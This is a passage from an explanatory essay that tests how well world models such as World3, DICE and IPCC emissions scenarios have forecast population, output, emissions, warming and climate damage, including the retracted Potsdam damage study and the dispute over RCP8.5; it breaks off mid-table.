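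Rates of change are a harder test. Herrington subtracted the actual change from the model's change and divided by the actual change, so a naive forecast of no change always scores −100%. All four scenarios did worse than that on food per person. They showed it falling while it was actually rising, and in the standard run it fell more than twice as fast as the real supply rose. This error matters more than most because a fall in food per person is one of the first steps in World3's collapse.

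Herrington warns that the measure exaggerates errors when the real quantity hardly changes. This explains much of the very large error for the footprint, which grew three to ten times too fast in the scenarios. The warning applies less to food, because the scenarios got the direction of change wrong. The food data ended in 2013, and the thesis compared that year with the scenarios' values for 2015, but a two-year difference is unlikely to have turned a fall into a rise.

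In the thesis, Branderhorst suggested that World3 misses how unevenly people share what they produce. The model has only one average person, so it cannot represent some people going hungry while others have plenty. The number of undernourished people had been rising since 2015, even though the world wasted about a third of the food it produced for people.

### The same score from different errors

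The thesis and the article report the same closest-fit counts, but some of the errors behind them changed. In the thesis, every scenario missed the rate of change in the death rate by 104 to 109 percent, far outside the tolerance. The manuscript of *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington 2021) submitted to the journal still had those figures. In the published article, the errors are 6 to 12 percent, well within the tolerance.

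That should have changed the counts. By the thesis's rule, death rate, food and footprint all failed in every scenario, yet the thesis lists only two variables without a match. The counts are therefore inconsistent with the thesis's figures, but they fit the errors published in the article, provided that all four scenarios tied on the death rate.

The published errors also show that the score does little to distinguish between scenarios. The counts match those errors if all four scenarios tied on death rate, pollution and resources, which accounts for 12 of the 20 points. Of the other eight, the technology run has four, the double-resources run three, the standard run one and the stabilized run none.

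The technology run ranks ahead of the double-resources run only because of human welfare. The technology run's rate of change for welfare was off by 40 percent, within the 50 percent limit, while the double-resources run's was off by 62 percent. Herrington points out that another year of data could erase this difference. The double-resources run ends in collapse and the technology run in a fairly soft landing, but the scenarios barely diverge before 2020, so earlier data could hardly distinguish them.

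A scenario can also fit well when its assumptions are wrong. The technology run assumes that pollution emissions fall 10 percent below their 2000 level by 2020 and 48 percent below it by 2040. Herrington notes that carbon dioxide emissions had risen. The run still tied for the best fit on pollution, because pollution builds up slowly and the scenarios had not yet diverged.

Branderhorst also repeated Turner's test on the 1972 version of World3. In 2014, the standard run had scored higher than the technology run, by six to three. Five more years of data and some different proxies reversed the order, putting the technology run ahead by four to three.

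Herrington was cautious about collapse, but she argued that growth would probably halt within about a decade of 2020 because it stops in both of the best-fitting scenarios. Both scenarios come from the same model, however, so the halt is still an assumption of that model, and no data up to 2019 could have tested it.

An earlier study, by Pasqualino and colleagues in 2015, instead adjusted the 2004 version of World3 to fit historical data. Herrington reports that they found society had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than the double-resources run assumes. They did not run their version into the future, so it is unclear whether those investments would have prevented the collapse in that run.

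### What a straight line would have done

World3 forecasts population better than its other variables, so population is a fair basis for comparing the model with a simpler rule. *The Limits to Growth* put the 1970 population at 3.6 billion, growing by 2.1 percent a year, or about 76 million people. A simple rule that adds 76 million people every year gives 5.9 billion in 2000, about 5 percent too low, and 7.4 billion in 2020, about 6 percent too low.

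In Herrington's comparison, the standard run was also 6 percent too low for 2020, even though it used a version of the model calibrated with two more decades of data. The other scenarios missed by 5 to 11 percent. A simple back-of-the-envelope calculation was therefore about as accurate as World3 on this variable.

However, extrapolating with a constant growth rate of 2.1 percent, instead of a constant yearly increase of 76 million, overestimates the 2020 population by nearly a third. A constant rate might well have seemed the more natural assumption in 1972, and avoiding it counts in World3's favor. This success comes mainly from the model's population sector, in which richer families have fewer children, and does not show that the sectors that cause the collapse are accurate.

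Simple extrapolation can also mislead. Turner took the trends in birth and death rates up to 2000, extended them forward, and found that the two rates might meet around 2030, give or take a decade, which would end population growth. In 2026 there are still about twice as many births as deaths.

### Thirty-five settings and a date

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted 35 settings in the 2004 version of the model to fit eight data series, most covering about fifty years. Their program tried a range of values for one setting at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest total error, and repeated this many times. The total error was a weighted average of the NRMSD for the eight series, with the most weight on population.

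The total fell from 0.3318 in the standard run to 0.2719, an 18 percent improvement. The recalibrated model still collapses, because of resource depletion, and Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030. Industrial output peaks around the time they were writing. Population peaks higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

This is an unusually precise claim for a World3 study, so the quality of the fit matters.

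| Data series | Error, standard run | Error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |

Three of the eight fits got worse. The error for human welfare doubled, and the errors for food and resources rose slightly. Resource depletion causes the collapse in this run, so the search improved the overall fit but made the most important sector less accurate.

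The error for food is also large in absolute terms. For food and four other series, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates instead of levels. A forecast of no growth would score 1 if real growth were steady, and somewhat more if it were uneven. The recalibrated model scores 1.108 for food, so it tracks changes in food supply about as well as assuming that food per person never changes.

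Nebel and colleagues held back no data for an out-of-sample test. They could have calibrated the model on data up to 2000 and then tested it against the next twenty years. A search that keeps only changes that reduce the total error will almost always find some improvement, especially with 35 settings to adjust. The lower error therefore does not show that the recalibrated model forecasts better than the original.

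Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The delay before pollution takes effect grows from 20 years to about 116, which helps make pollution peak some fifty years later. A program that only minimises error can return such values unless someone sets limits on them.

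The largest reported change raises the lifetime of industrial capital from a default of 2 years to 15.24. But 2 years cannot be World3's real default. In the model, it takes about three units of capital to produce one unit of output a year. With a two-year lifetime, 300 units of capital would lose 150 units a year and produce at most 100, so industry would shrink even if people consumed nothing. World3's published code uses 14 years. If the 2 is a misprint, the recalibration changed this setting by only 9 percent. If the program did start from 2, it began its search with an economy that could not grow.

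The data do not settle the size of the resource stock either. The published run starts with 30 percent more resources than the standard run. When Nebel and colleagues began the search with twice the standard stock, the search ended at a value between one and two times the standard, with a slightly lower error than a search that began from the standard stock. The final value therefore depends partly on where the search starts, yet the size of the initial stock helps determine when the collapse comes and whether depletion or pollution causes it.

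Nebel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that "the accuracy of the timing of the peak cannot be relied upon", because resources and pollution, the sectors that trigger collapse, are also the hardest to compare with data. They trust the model's equations only while the variables are rising, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. These warnings are sensible, but they leave little support for a window as narrow as 2024 to 2030.

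### The window so far

Nebel and colleagues saw possible signs of a turning point in the latest data. The human development index, which combines health, education and income, began to fall after 2019. The education index fell in 2021, and the death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. These changes happened during the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of shock that World3 does not represent.

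The human development index has since recovered, and the United Nations Development Programme put it at a record 0.756 for 2023. World manufacturing output grew in both 2024 and 2025, although in the recalibrated run it had already peaked by then. Farmers harvested about three billion tonnes of cereals in 2025, also a record, and the harvest grew faster than the population.

In the 2004 standard run, world population starts to fall around 2030. In 2026 it was still growing by roughly 70 million a year, with about 130 million births and 60 million deaths. For growth to stop by 2030, deaths would have to roughly double or births fall by about half.

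The forecast period runs to the end of 2030, so the forecast has not yet failed completely. Industrial output could still fall sharply, as it did briefly in 2008 and 2020. But a recession alone would not confirm the model, because recessions have many causes. The forecast is for lasting falls in industrial output and food per person, caused by the rising cost of resources. If both are at or above their 2023 levels in 2030, the forecast will have been wrong.

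### Forecasts without a sharp fall

Some of the people closest to World3 had already moved away from forecasting sudden collapse. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the 1972 book, had concluded by 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and that pollution would be what stopped growth. In 2012 he published *2052*, a forecast for the next forty years made with a different model. As Branderhorst summarises it, consumption and world output stagnate around the middle of the century and then decline, without overshoot and collapse. The book describes a high-tech world with a shrinking population, an altered climate and less wild nature.

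The Club of Rome and several research institutes launched Earth4All in 2022, fifty years after *The Limits to Growth*. Its model divides the world into regions and includes inequality and social tension, which World3 leaves out. Nebel and colleagues note that Earth4All's scenarios no longer contain sharp declines in the main variables. In the "Too Little Too Late" scenario, climate damage and social tension slowly reduce well-being, while in "Giant Leap" major policy changes reverse that decline.

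In a 2022 report quoted by the UC Davis Road Ecology Center, Herrington wrote that with either model's scenarios "we are ultimately talking about values". That is a reasonable way to use scenarios, but values cannot be checked against data. Randers's forecast of a mid-century decline can eventually be tested, but for the next two decades a world heading for that decline would look much like one in which growth merely slows.

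## Models that put a price on climate damage

William Nordhaus, who had accused Forrester of measurement without data, later built a world model called DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. He started work on it in 1989 and published it in 1992. DICE is a cost-benefit integrated assessment model (IAM), which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of the warming those cuts would prevent. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes it as the most widely used climate IAM. The United States and other governments have used it to calculate the *social cost of carbon*, the monetary value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

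### From output to damage

DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes a single product. Leaving out land use, other gases and time lags, the 2023 version works like this:

potential output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

emissions = potential output × CO₂ per unit of output × (1 − share of emissions avoided)

warming = 3 °C × log₂(CO₂ concentration / pre-industrial concentration)

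damage = a × warming²

actual output = potential output × (1 − damage) × (1 − cost of avoiding emissions)

In 2015, for example, world output of about $118 trillion came with 36.5 billion tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide, or 0.31 tonnes per thousand dollars. Oceans and land absorb part of each year's emissions, and the rest raises the concentration in the air. Each doubling of that concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. The damage from this warming lowers output, which leaves less to invest in capital for the next year's production.

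The parts of the model are less tightly coupled than in World3. Population and technology follow paths that the modellers set in advance, and warming does not change them. Users can impose a climate policy or have the program search for the savings and emission cuts that give the highest total well-being, with less weight on well-being further in the future.

The coefficient a determines how much harm a given warming does. At 3 °C, the last two versions give:

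DICE-2016: 0.00236 × 3² = 0.0212, or 2.1 percent of output

DICE-2023: 0.003467 × 3² = 0.0312, or 3.1 percent of output

Both results match the published percentages. The new coefficient is about 47 percent larger than the old one, although Barrage and Nordhaus describe it as almost twice as large.

Barrage and Nordhaus reached 3.1 percent by adding 1.6 points from a survey of published studies, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 points based on their own judgement of what the studies miss. Those studies generally leave out extreme events, biodiversity loss and social unrest. The formula gives 12.5 percent at 6 °C, but Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using it above 4 °C.

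DICE subtracts these losses from the output of a growing economy, not from today's output. In the 2016 version, output per person in 2100 is about five times what it was in 2015. If climate damage halved that, people would still be more than twice as rich as in 2015. Unlike World3, whose structure makes collapse hard to avoid, DICE has a structure that nearly rules it out, because the technology behind growth keeps improving whatever happens to the climate.

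### Nordhaus checks his own forecasts

Few modellers have reviewed their old results as openly as Nordhaus did in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (2018). He reran the 1992 code and compared its output with the 2016 version. The original model used data from the mid-1980s, so its figures for 2015 are out-of-sample forecasts about thirty years ahead. A minus sign in the table means the forecast was too low.

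| Quantity in 2015 | 1992 model | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 6.87 | 7.40 | −7% |
| World output (trillions of 2010 dollars) | 77.6 | 105.0 | −26% |
| CO₂ per $1,000 of output (tonnes) | 0.607 | 0.350 | +73% |
| Industrial CO₂ emissions (billion tonnes) | 42.3 | 35.7 | +18% |
| Warming effect of other gases (watts per m²) | 0.89 | 0.50 | +78% |
| CO₂ concentration (parts per million) | 399 | 400 | 0% |
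| Warming (°C) | 1.16 | 0.85 | +36% |

Part of the error for output comes from a change in how output is measured. In 1992 economists usually converted foreign output into dollars at market exchange rates. Most now use purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries and so makes their economies count for more. Nordhaus attributes most of the revision to this switch. The switch also inflates the error for carbon dioxide per dollar, because that measure divides emissions by output. Total emissions don't depend on exchange rates, and the model's figure for them was 18 percent too high. The world decarbonised faster than Nordhaus had assumed, but probably by much less than the 73 percent error suggests.

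The other gases include CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The 1992 baseline projected far too many CFCs because the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out, had not yet proved effective. This forecast failed because governments changed course, as many builders of alarming models say they hope governments will.

The forecast for carbon dioxide concentration was nearly perfect, but concentration changes so slowly that it is hard for a thirty-year forecast to be far off. In 1990 it was about 354 parts per million and had been rising by about 1.6 a year. Extending that trend to 2015 gives 394, which is also within 2 percent of the actual level.

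Published estimates of the model's temperature error differ. By the figures in the table, the model overestimated warming by a third, yet elsewhere in the same article Nordhaus puts the error at only 0.06 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the working paper for their later article, compare a forecast of 1.17 °C with an actual 1.15 °C and call the result remarkably reliable. The starting date most likely explains the difference, since they count warming from 1765, while the table's 0.85 °C is roughly the warming since the late nineteenth century.

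The long-range forecasts of output have clearly done badly. The 1992 model put world output in 2100 at $219 trillion, and the 2016 version put it at $816 trillion. The exchange rates explain part of the difference, but Nordhaus had also assumed that productivity growth would drop sharply after 2025. Between 2015 and 2100, output per person grows by about 0.8 percent a year in the 1992 model and by a little under 2 percent in the 2016 version. The 2023 working paper calls the history of these projections "a complete disaster" and blames the pessimism about growth that was common in the 1980s, citing *The Limits to Growth* as an example. Nordhaus had attacked that pessimism in Forrester's work, but DICE still included some of it.

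Nordhaus is somewhat reassured that most of the revisions fall within about one standard deviation of the model's estimated uncertainty. But the revision to output in 2100 is 1.03 standard deviations by the 2016 estimate of uncertainty and nearly three by the 2008 estimate. It looks small by the 2016 estimate because modellers widened the range of uncertainty after most of the unexpected change had occurred.

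Agreement among models is also an unreliable guide to uncertainty. In one comparison of several IAMs, central projections of carbon dioxide in 2100 ranged only from 800 to 906 parts per million. When Nordhaus varied five uncertain settings within DICE alone, the middle 90 percent of results ranged from 578 to 1,561 parts per million.

### How modest errors became a sevenfold one

The biggest revision was to the social cost of carbon. For a tonne emitted in 2015, the 1992 model implies a cost of $4.54 and the 2016 version implies $30.98. Nordhaus calculated the older figure retrospectively, because DICE results did not include the social cost of carbon until 2008.

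To get the cost of a tonne, the model follows it through every link in the chain. It calculates how long the carbon stays in the air, how much it warms the planet, what share of output that warming destroys, how large output is by then, and how much a future loss counts today. Each answer multiplies the next, so the errors multiply too. Nordhaus changed one part of the 1992 model at a time and recorded the effect:

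| Part of the model that changed | Effect on the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | × 1.66 |
| Damage function | × 1.59 |
| Weight given to future consumption | × 1.47 |
| Starting level of output | × 1.36 |
| Productivity growth | × 1.15 |
| Remaining changes in the 2016 version | × 1.13 |
| Climate model and its settings | × 1.08 and × 1.02 |
| Starting emissions and concentrations | × 0.99 |
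| CO₂ per unit of output | × 0.91 |
| All together | × 6.8 |

No single change raised the cost by more than 66 percent. Adding the percentages together would have raised it 3.4 times, to about $15, but the changes multiplied and produced twice that. Errors in opposite directions would have partly cancelled, but eight of these ten pushed the cost up.

The weight given to future consumption is also partly a moral choice, which no measurement will settle. DICE-2023 puts the social cost of carbon at $66 a tonne for 2020. The same model gives $32 with a fixed discount rate of 5 percent a year and $485 with 1 percent. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which introduced a rival model called GIVE, arrived at $185 with a rate of 2 percent, and DICE-2023 gives $176 at that rate. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two models therefore comes from their discount rates,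 which partly reflect a judgment about how much people should care about their descendants.

### Testing the growth model on the past

Economic growth raises the estimate because a richer world emits more and has more to lose, but it also lowers the estimate because economists discount a richer world's losses more heavily, reasoning that richer people need each dollar less. A common rule sets the discount rate at 1 percent plus twice the growth rate. If growth is 1 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today. If growth is 2 percent, it is worth about 70 cents.

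In *Model confirmation in climate economics*, Millner and McDermott (2016) tested whether the growth model inside DICE can forecast. They chose the United States because it has detailed records back to 1870 and was at the technological frontier for much of the twentieth century. In DICE, growth comes mainly from total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of capital and labour. The model assumes that productivity growth decays smoothly from a starting rate, and modellers estimate both the starting rate and the speed of decay from past data.

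Millner and McDermott first calibrated the model on data from 1870 to 1920, then used it to forecast the rest of the century. They made the test easy by using the true size of the future labour force. The model fitted its fifty years of training data well but badly underestimated technological progress after the Second World War. The error grew in the forecast of total output, because underestimating productivity in one year led to underestimating investment for the next.

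Because a single starting year might have been unrepresentative, they repeated the test for each year from 1900 to 1980, calibrating the model on the previous thirty years and forecasting the next thirty. In most cases, actual growth fell outside the model's 95 percent range. When they used fifty-year windows, the forecasts made after the war did well and the earlier ones did poorly. Checking only the most recent sixty years would have made the model look much better than it was.

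Like von Foerster's margin for doomsday, those ranges cover only uncertainty about the model's settings. The test covers only one country, whose growth may be more erratic than the world's. The article also doesn't compare the model with a naive baseline, so it shows that the model forecasts poorly but not that a simpler one would do better. Millner and McDermott also tried two more elaborate models, which treat technical progress as a result of economic activity. One or both gave wildly unstable predictions or could not be estimated from the data.

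Their explanation is that economists built growth models for a different purpose, which was to help explain why one country grew faster than another. In these models, productivity is whatever capital and labour leave unexplained. Forecasters must predict that unexplained part, and nobody has a reliable theory of it. If the model forecasts poorly over thirty years even with the labour force known in advance, a single projection to 2100 deserves very little trust. Millner and McDermott recommend basing policy on several models with different structures, and on decision methods that do not treat the results as known probabilities.

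### Is the damage function made up?

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks the damage function is in a worse position than the growth model, which can at least be tested. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he calls IAMs "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and their account of climate impacts "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". He adds that they provide no information about the risk of a catastrophe, which he considers the main reason for strict climate policy.

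Resources for the Future's *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* replies that this criticism is a distortion, because the functions, though simple, have transparent assumptions and draw on detailed studies of particular sectors that are grounded in economic reasoning. This answers the charge that modellers make up their numbers, but it does less to justify the shape of the curve. Theory gives no particular reason to square the temperature instead of cubing it, and the choice matters most at temperatures for which there are no observations.

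Nordhaus concedes much of this. He writes that the original function was "cobbled together based on very rudimentary primary information", and that there are no useful historical observations of damage because the future climate will be so unlike the past.

In *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2021), Steve Keen faults the underlying studies for assuming that about 90 percent of output was safe because it happens indoors, and for using the relationship between temperature and income across places today as a proxy for the effect of warming over time. The journal's page for the article (2020) lists a third fault, the use of surveys in which optimistic economists diluted scientists' warnings.

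The first two points are strong. Indoor work still depends on food, water, electricity and roads. Warm places today trade with cool ones and have had centuries to adapt, whereas global warming changes every region at once. Studies that estimate the harm to each sector separately and add up the results can also miss how one loss causes another, as when a failed harvest brings down a government.

Keen's own conclusion is less secure. In the abstract of the Spanish edition, *La pésima economía neoclásica del cambio climático* (2021), he considers it feasible that damage will be at least ten times what economists forecast, and perhaps enough to threaten civilisation. Ten times the DICE-2016 figure would be a loss of 21 percent of output at 3 °C of warming. The lack of data that undermines the economists' low estimate also leaves Keen's higher one unsupported. It justifies a wide range of estimates,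 and arguably caution, but it can't show where in that range the true figure lies.

### A figure that depended on Uzbekistan

Another approach is to estimate future damage from the effects of past weather. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research did this in *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Nature published in April 2024. They measured how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in regions around the world, and applied the results to projected warming.

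The paper's press release, quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025), said the world would lose 19 percent of its income by 2050 even if it cut emissions drastically. It put the damage at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. The projected loss was $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). As with DICE, these losses are relative to a world without the extra warming, so the paper did not forecast that incomes would fall.

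Under current policies, DICE-2023 projects about 2.15 °C of warming in 2050 and damage equal to 1.6 percent of world output. The Potsdam study's estimate is more than ten times as large, mainly because a change in climate could slow growth for years afterwards in its model, and the losses accumulated. In DICE, each year's damage depends on that year's temperature.

In August 2025 Nature published two critiques of the study. One group of critics found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 were wrong. Uzbekistan produces about 0.1 percent of world output, but leaving it out cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62 percent to 23 percent. The other group argued that neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so they provide less independent evidence than the study assumed.

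Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed the method. Their estimate for mid-century fell from 19 to 17 percent, or from $38 trillion to about $32 trillion a year, and its range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) presented the new analysis in August. Nature decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December. They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised", and the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said they would submit a new version for review.

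The estimate for 2050 changed only slightly, but the same data error had nearly tripled the estimated loss for 2100, because a small error in growth accumulates over the additional fifty years. Christof Schötz, a colleague of the three and one of the critics, told The New York Times that the paper could not serve as a basis for reliable projections. The Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not* (2025) reprints his remark.

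The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had just based new estimates of climate losses on the study, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The institute argues that climate change remains a threat even though the right figure is disputed. That is correct, because a faulty estimate of large damage is not evidence that damage will be small.

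### What today's warming can settle

Anyone can score a climate-economy model on output, emissions and temperature if the units and starting dates are fixed beforehand. Damage is harder to score, even for warming that has already happened, because nobody can observe the world economy without warming, so researchers have to estimate the loss statistically. At 1.5 °C, which is close to today's level, the DICE-2016 function gives a loss of 0.53 percent of output and the DICE-2023 function gives 0.78 percent. The difference is about one month of world economic growth, and bad data from one country can change the statistical estimate by more than that.

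The damage functions diverge only at temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran DICE with a damage estimate by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, which puts the loss at 9 percent of output for 3 °C. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* tests two steeper functions in RICE, the regional version of DICE. One halves world output at 6 °C, where DICE-2023 gives a loss of 12.5 percent, and the other halves it at 4 °C, where DICE-2023 gives 5.5 percent. Testing which function is right would require the warming that the models are meant to help governments avoid.

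Governments have to choose a policy before then, and the choice can depend on the untested damage estimate. With the standard damage function, the best policy in DICE-2023 lets warming reach 2.6 °C by 2100. Holding warming to 2 °C passes the cost-benefit test if Howard and Sterner's figure is used instead.

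## Emissions scenarios and climate physics

Process-based IAMs replace DICE's single ratio of emissions to output with a detailed account of power stations, vehicles, factories and farmland. They generally leave out climate damage. They mainly produce emissions scenarios, which climate scientists feed into physical models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, drew on more than 1,100 of these scenarios for its 2014 report.

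*Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) describes these models as tools for answering what-if questions. Modellers start with a storyline, such as rapid growth on fossil fuels or rivalry between regions, and turn it into paths for population, economic output and technology costs. The model then calculates how much energy people would use, which fuels and machines would supply it, and what that would cost, often in steps of five or ten years. Power stations last for decades, so the mix changes slowly. In a *baseline* scenario, governments adopt no climate policy. In a *mitigation* scenario, the modellers set a limit, such as 2 °C of warming, and the model calculates the cheapest way to stay within it.

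### Four factors

To find out why a scenario missed, analysts split emissions into four factors with the *Kaya identity*:

CO₂ = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

The identity is true by definition, because everything on the right except CO₂ cancels out. It can't predict emissions by itself, but it shows which factors a forecast error came from. When growth rates are small, the rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. The table uses invented round numbers, in percent a year.

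| Factor | Forecast | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GDP per person | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Energy per unit of GDP | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| CO₂ per unit of energy | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Emissions | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

In outcome A, two errors in the same direction make the forecast of annual emissions growth 1.3 percentage points too high. The forecast overstates emissions by about 17 percent after 12 years and by a factor of more than three after 95 years. In outcome B, the emissions forecast is exactly right even though the economy grows much more slowly than expected.

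Outcome B is less of a coincidence than it looks, because GDP is the denominator of the third factor. A modeller who gets energy use right but GDP too high will therefore get energy per unit of GDP too low. The two errors cancel, so anyone who checks only emissions will miss both.

### Too high since 2005

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, applied the identity to two sets of baselines. One came from the IPCC's 2014 report, and the other from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines that modellers developed for the next report. Burgess and colleagues compared the growth rates projected for 2005 to 2020 with the actual rates from 2005 to 2017. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83 percent of the older baselines and 73 percent of the SSP baselines.

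| Factor | Error in the baselines |
|---|---|
| Population | Very small |
| GDP per person | Too high, by about 1 to 3 points a year in developing regions |
| Energy per unit of GDP | About right worldwide, but too high in rich countries and too low in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa |
| CO₂ per unit of energy | Slightly too high in nearly every region |

Leaving out 2008 and 2009, the years of the financial crisis, removes nearly all of the scenarios' GDP error in rich countries but makes little difference in most developing regions. There, Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. The scenarios assumed smooth growth and did not include political breakdowns of this kind. A projection to 2100 covers many decades in which other shocks will occur, so calling these events exceptional does not excuse the error.

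A shortfall in growth is also hard to make up. Suppose a region's income per person grew one percentage point a year less than projected for 15 years, and its projected growth after that is 2 percent a year. The region would have to grow by 2.75 percent a year to return to the projected path by 2040, or by 2.19 percent a year to return to it by 2100. Burgess and colleagues consider catching up by 2040 unlikely for most regions, but catching up by 2100 possible.

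They also compared the baselines with the International Energy Agency's outlook to 2040 and found that CO₂ per unit of energy becomes a major source of divergence. In the high-emission baselines, coal use per person grows several-fold by 2100, while the agency expected it to fall. This compares two forecasts, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with observed data from 2005 to 2017.

### Close to the middle since 1990

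Two weeks earlier, *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It compared four generations of IPCC scenarios, the first from 1990, with actual emissions and found no systematic bias in either direction. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2018, close to the middle scenarios. Two of the researchers, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, had helped produce some of the scenarios.

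A simple rule that extended the long-run trend would have been less accurate. By Pedersen and colleagues' figures, emissions grew about 2.8 percent a year between 1900 and 1990. Extending that rate from 1990 would have overestimated 2018 emissions by about a third.

Part of the scenarios' success came from errors that cancelled out, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Emissions grew slowly from 1992 to 1998, quickly from 1999 to 2012, and slowly again after that. Critics called the scenarios too low during the fast years and too high during slower ones. Most scenarios also overestimated emissions growth in rich countries and underestimated it elsewhere, notably in China and India. The 1992 scenarios projected that non-fossil energy would grow by 2.8 to 4.9 percent a year, but it grew by only 1.7 percent.

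The two studies differ more in their scoring than in their facts. Pedersen and colleagues start in 1990, so slow emissions growth in the 1990s offsets the boom that followed. Burgess and colleagues start in 2005, when both of their scenario sets begin. Modellers had built those sets during or after the boom, and Pedersen and colleagues note that the lowest scenarios rose with each new generation, perhaps because modellers had taken the latest emissions into account. Growth then slowed, and Pedersen and colleagues themselves report that emissions from 2010 to 2018 were at the low end of the SSP baselines.

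The assessment also depends on the test and the choice of scenarios. An outcome below 73 percent of the baselines is still within their range, so it can count as a success or a failure. Pedersen and colleagues also compared emissions with a few selected scenarios, and the SSP scenarios about a shift to sustainability were among the closest. The middle of the SSP range would have been too high as a forecast. Both studies found that the SSP baselines had overestimated world economic growth since 2005.

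### The fight over RCP8.5

The most fiercely disputed scenario is RCP8.5, from 2011. It is named for its *radiative forcing*, the extra heating of the planet caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences, which reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, coal use grows five- or sixfold, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

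Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the developers of RCP8.5 chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. Many researchers nevertheless presented this worst case as "business as usual", in practice treating it as a forecast, partly because the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly. A US government assessment in 2018 and an IPCC report on the oceans in 2019 both used it as a reference case.

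In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the RCP8.5 emissions scenario. Defenders replied in 2020 that RCP8.5 had tracked total emissions closely so far. That was true, but only because emissions from clearing land had been higher than the scenario assumed, which made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels. Burgess and colleagues add that the match would last until 2050 only if land-use emissions exceeded those in every SSP scenario.

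Burgess told the science magazine Eos that the newer version of the scenario, SSP5-8.5, puts income per person above $120,000 in every region by 2100, while other studies suggest that so much warming would make large parts of the tropics almost uninhabitable. The two conflict because the models calculate how the economy warms the climate but leave out how the warming harms the economy. Modellers do this on purpose, so that other researchers can use the scenarios to estimate the damage without counting it twice. The omission is reasonable for that use, but it makes the richest and hottest scenarios poor descriptions of a possible future.

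*Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2019) argues that both sides of the dispute over RCP8.5 have a point, because they use scenarios for different purposes. RCP8.5 can help scientists explore the effects of extreme warming, but a city cannot use it to estimate how likely a flood is, since nobody has assigned the scenario a probability. The paper tries to supply probabilities with a simple model similar to DICE. In a hindcast from 1900, the model's central runs missed the surge in emissions after 2000, and its ranges for the years after 1950 were much too wide. Modellers who add probabilities still face the difficulty of forecasting the economy.

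### The scenarios for the next IPCC report

In April 2026, the scenario developers lowered the top of their emissions range. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions. They describe seven new scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of coordinated climate model runs. In the High scenario, governments roll back existing climate policies, and in Medium, policies stay as they were in 2025. None of the seven is a baseline without climate policy.

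The full data followed in September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| | SSP5-8.5 | New High | New Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
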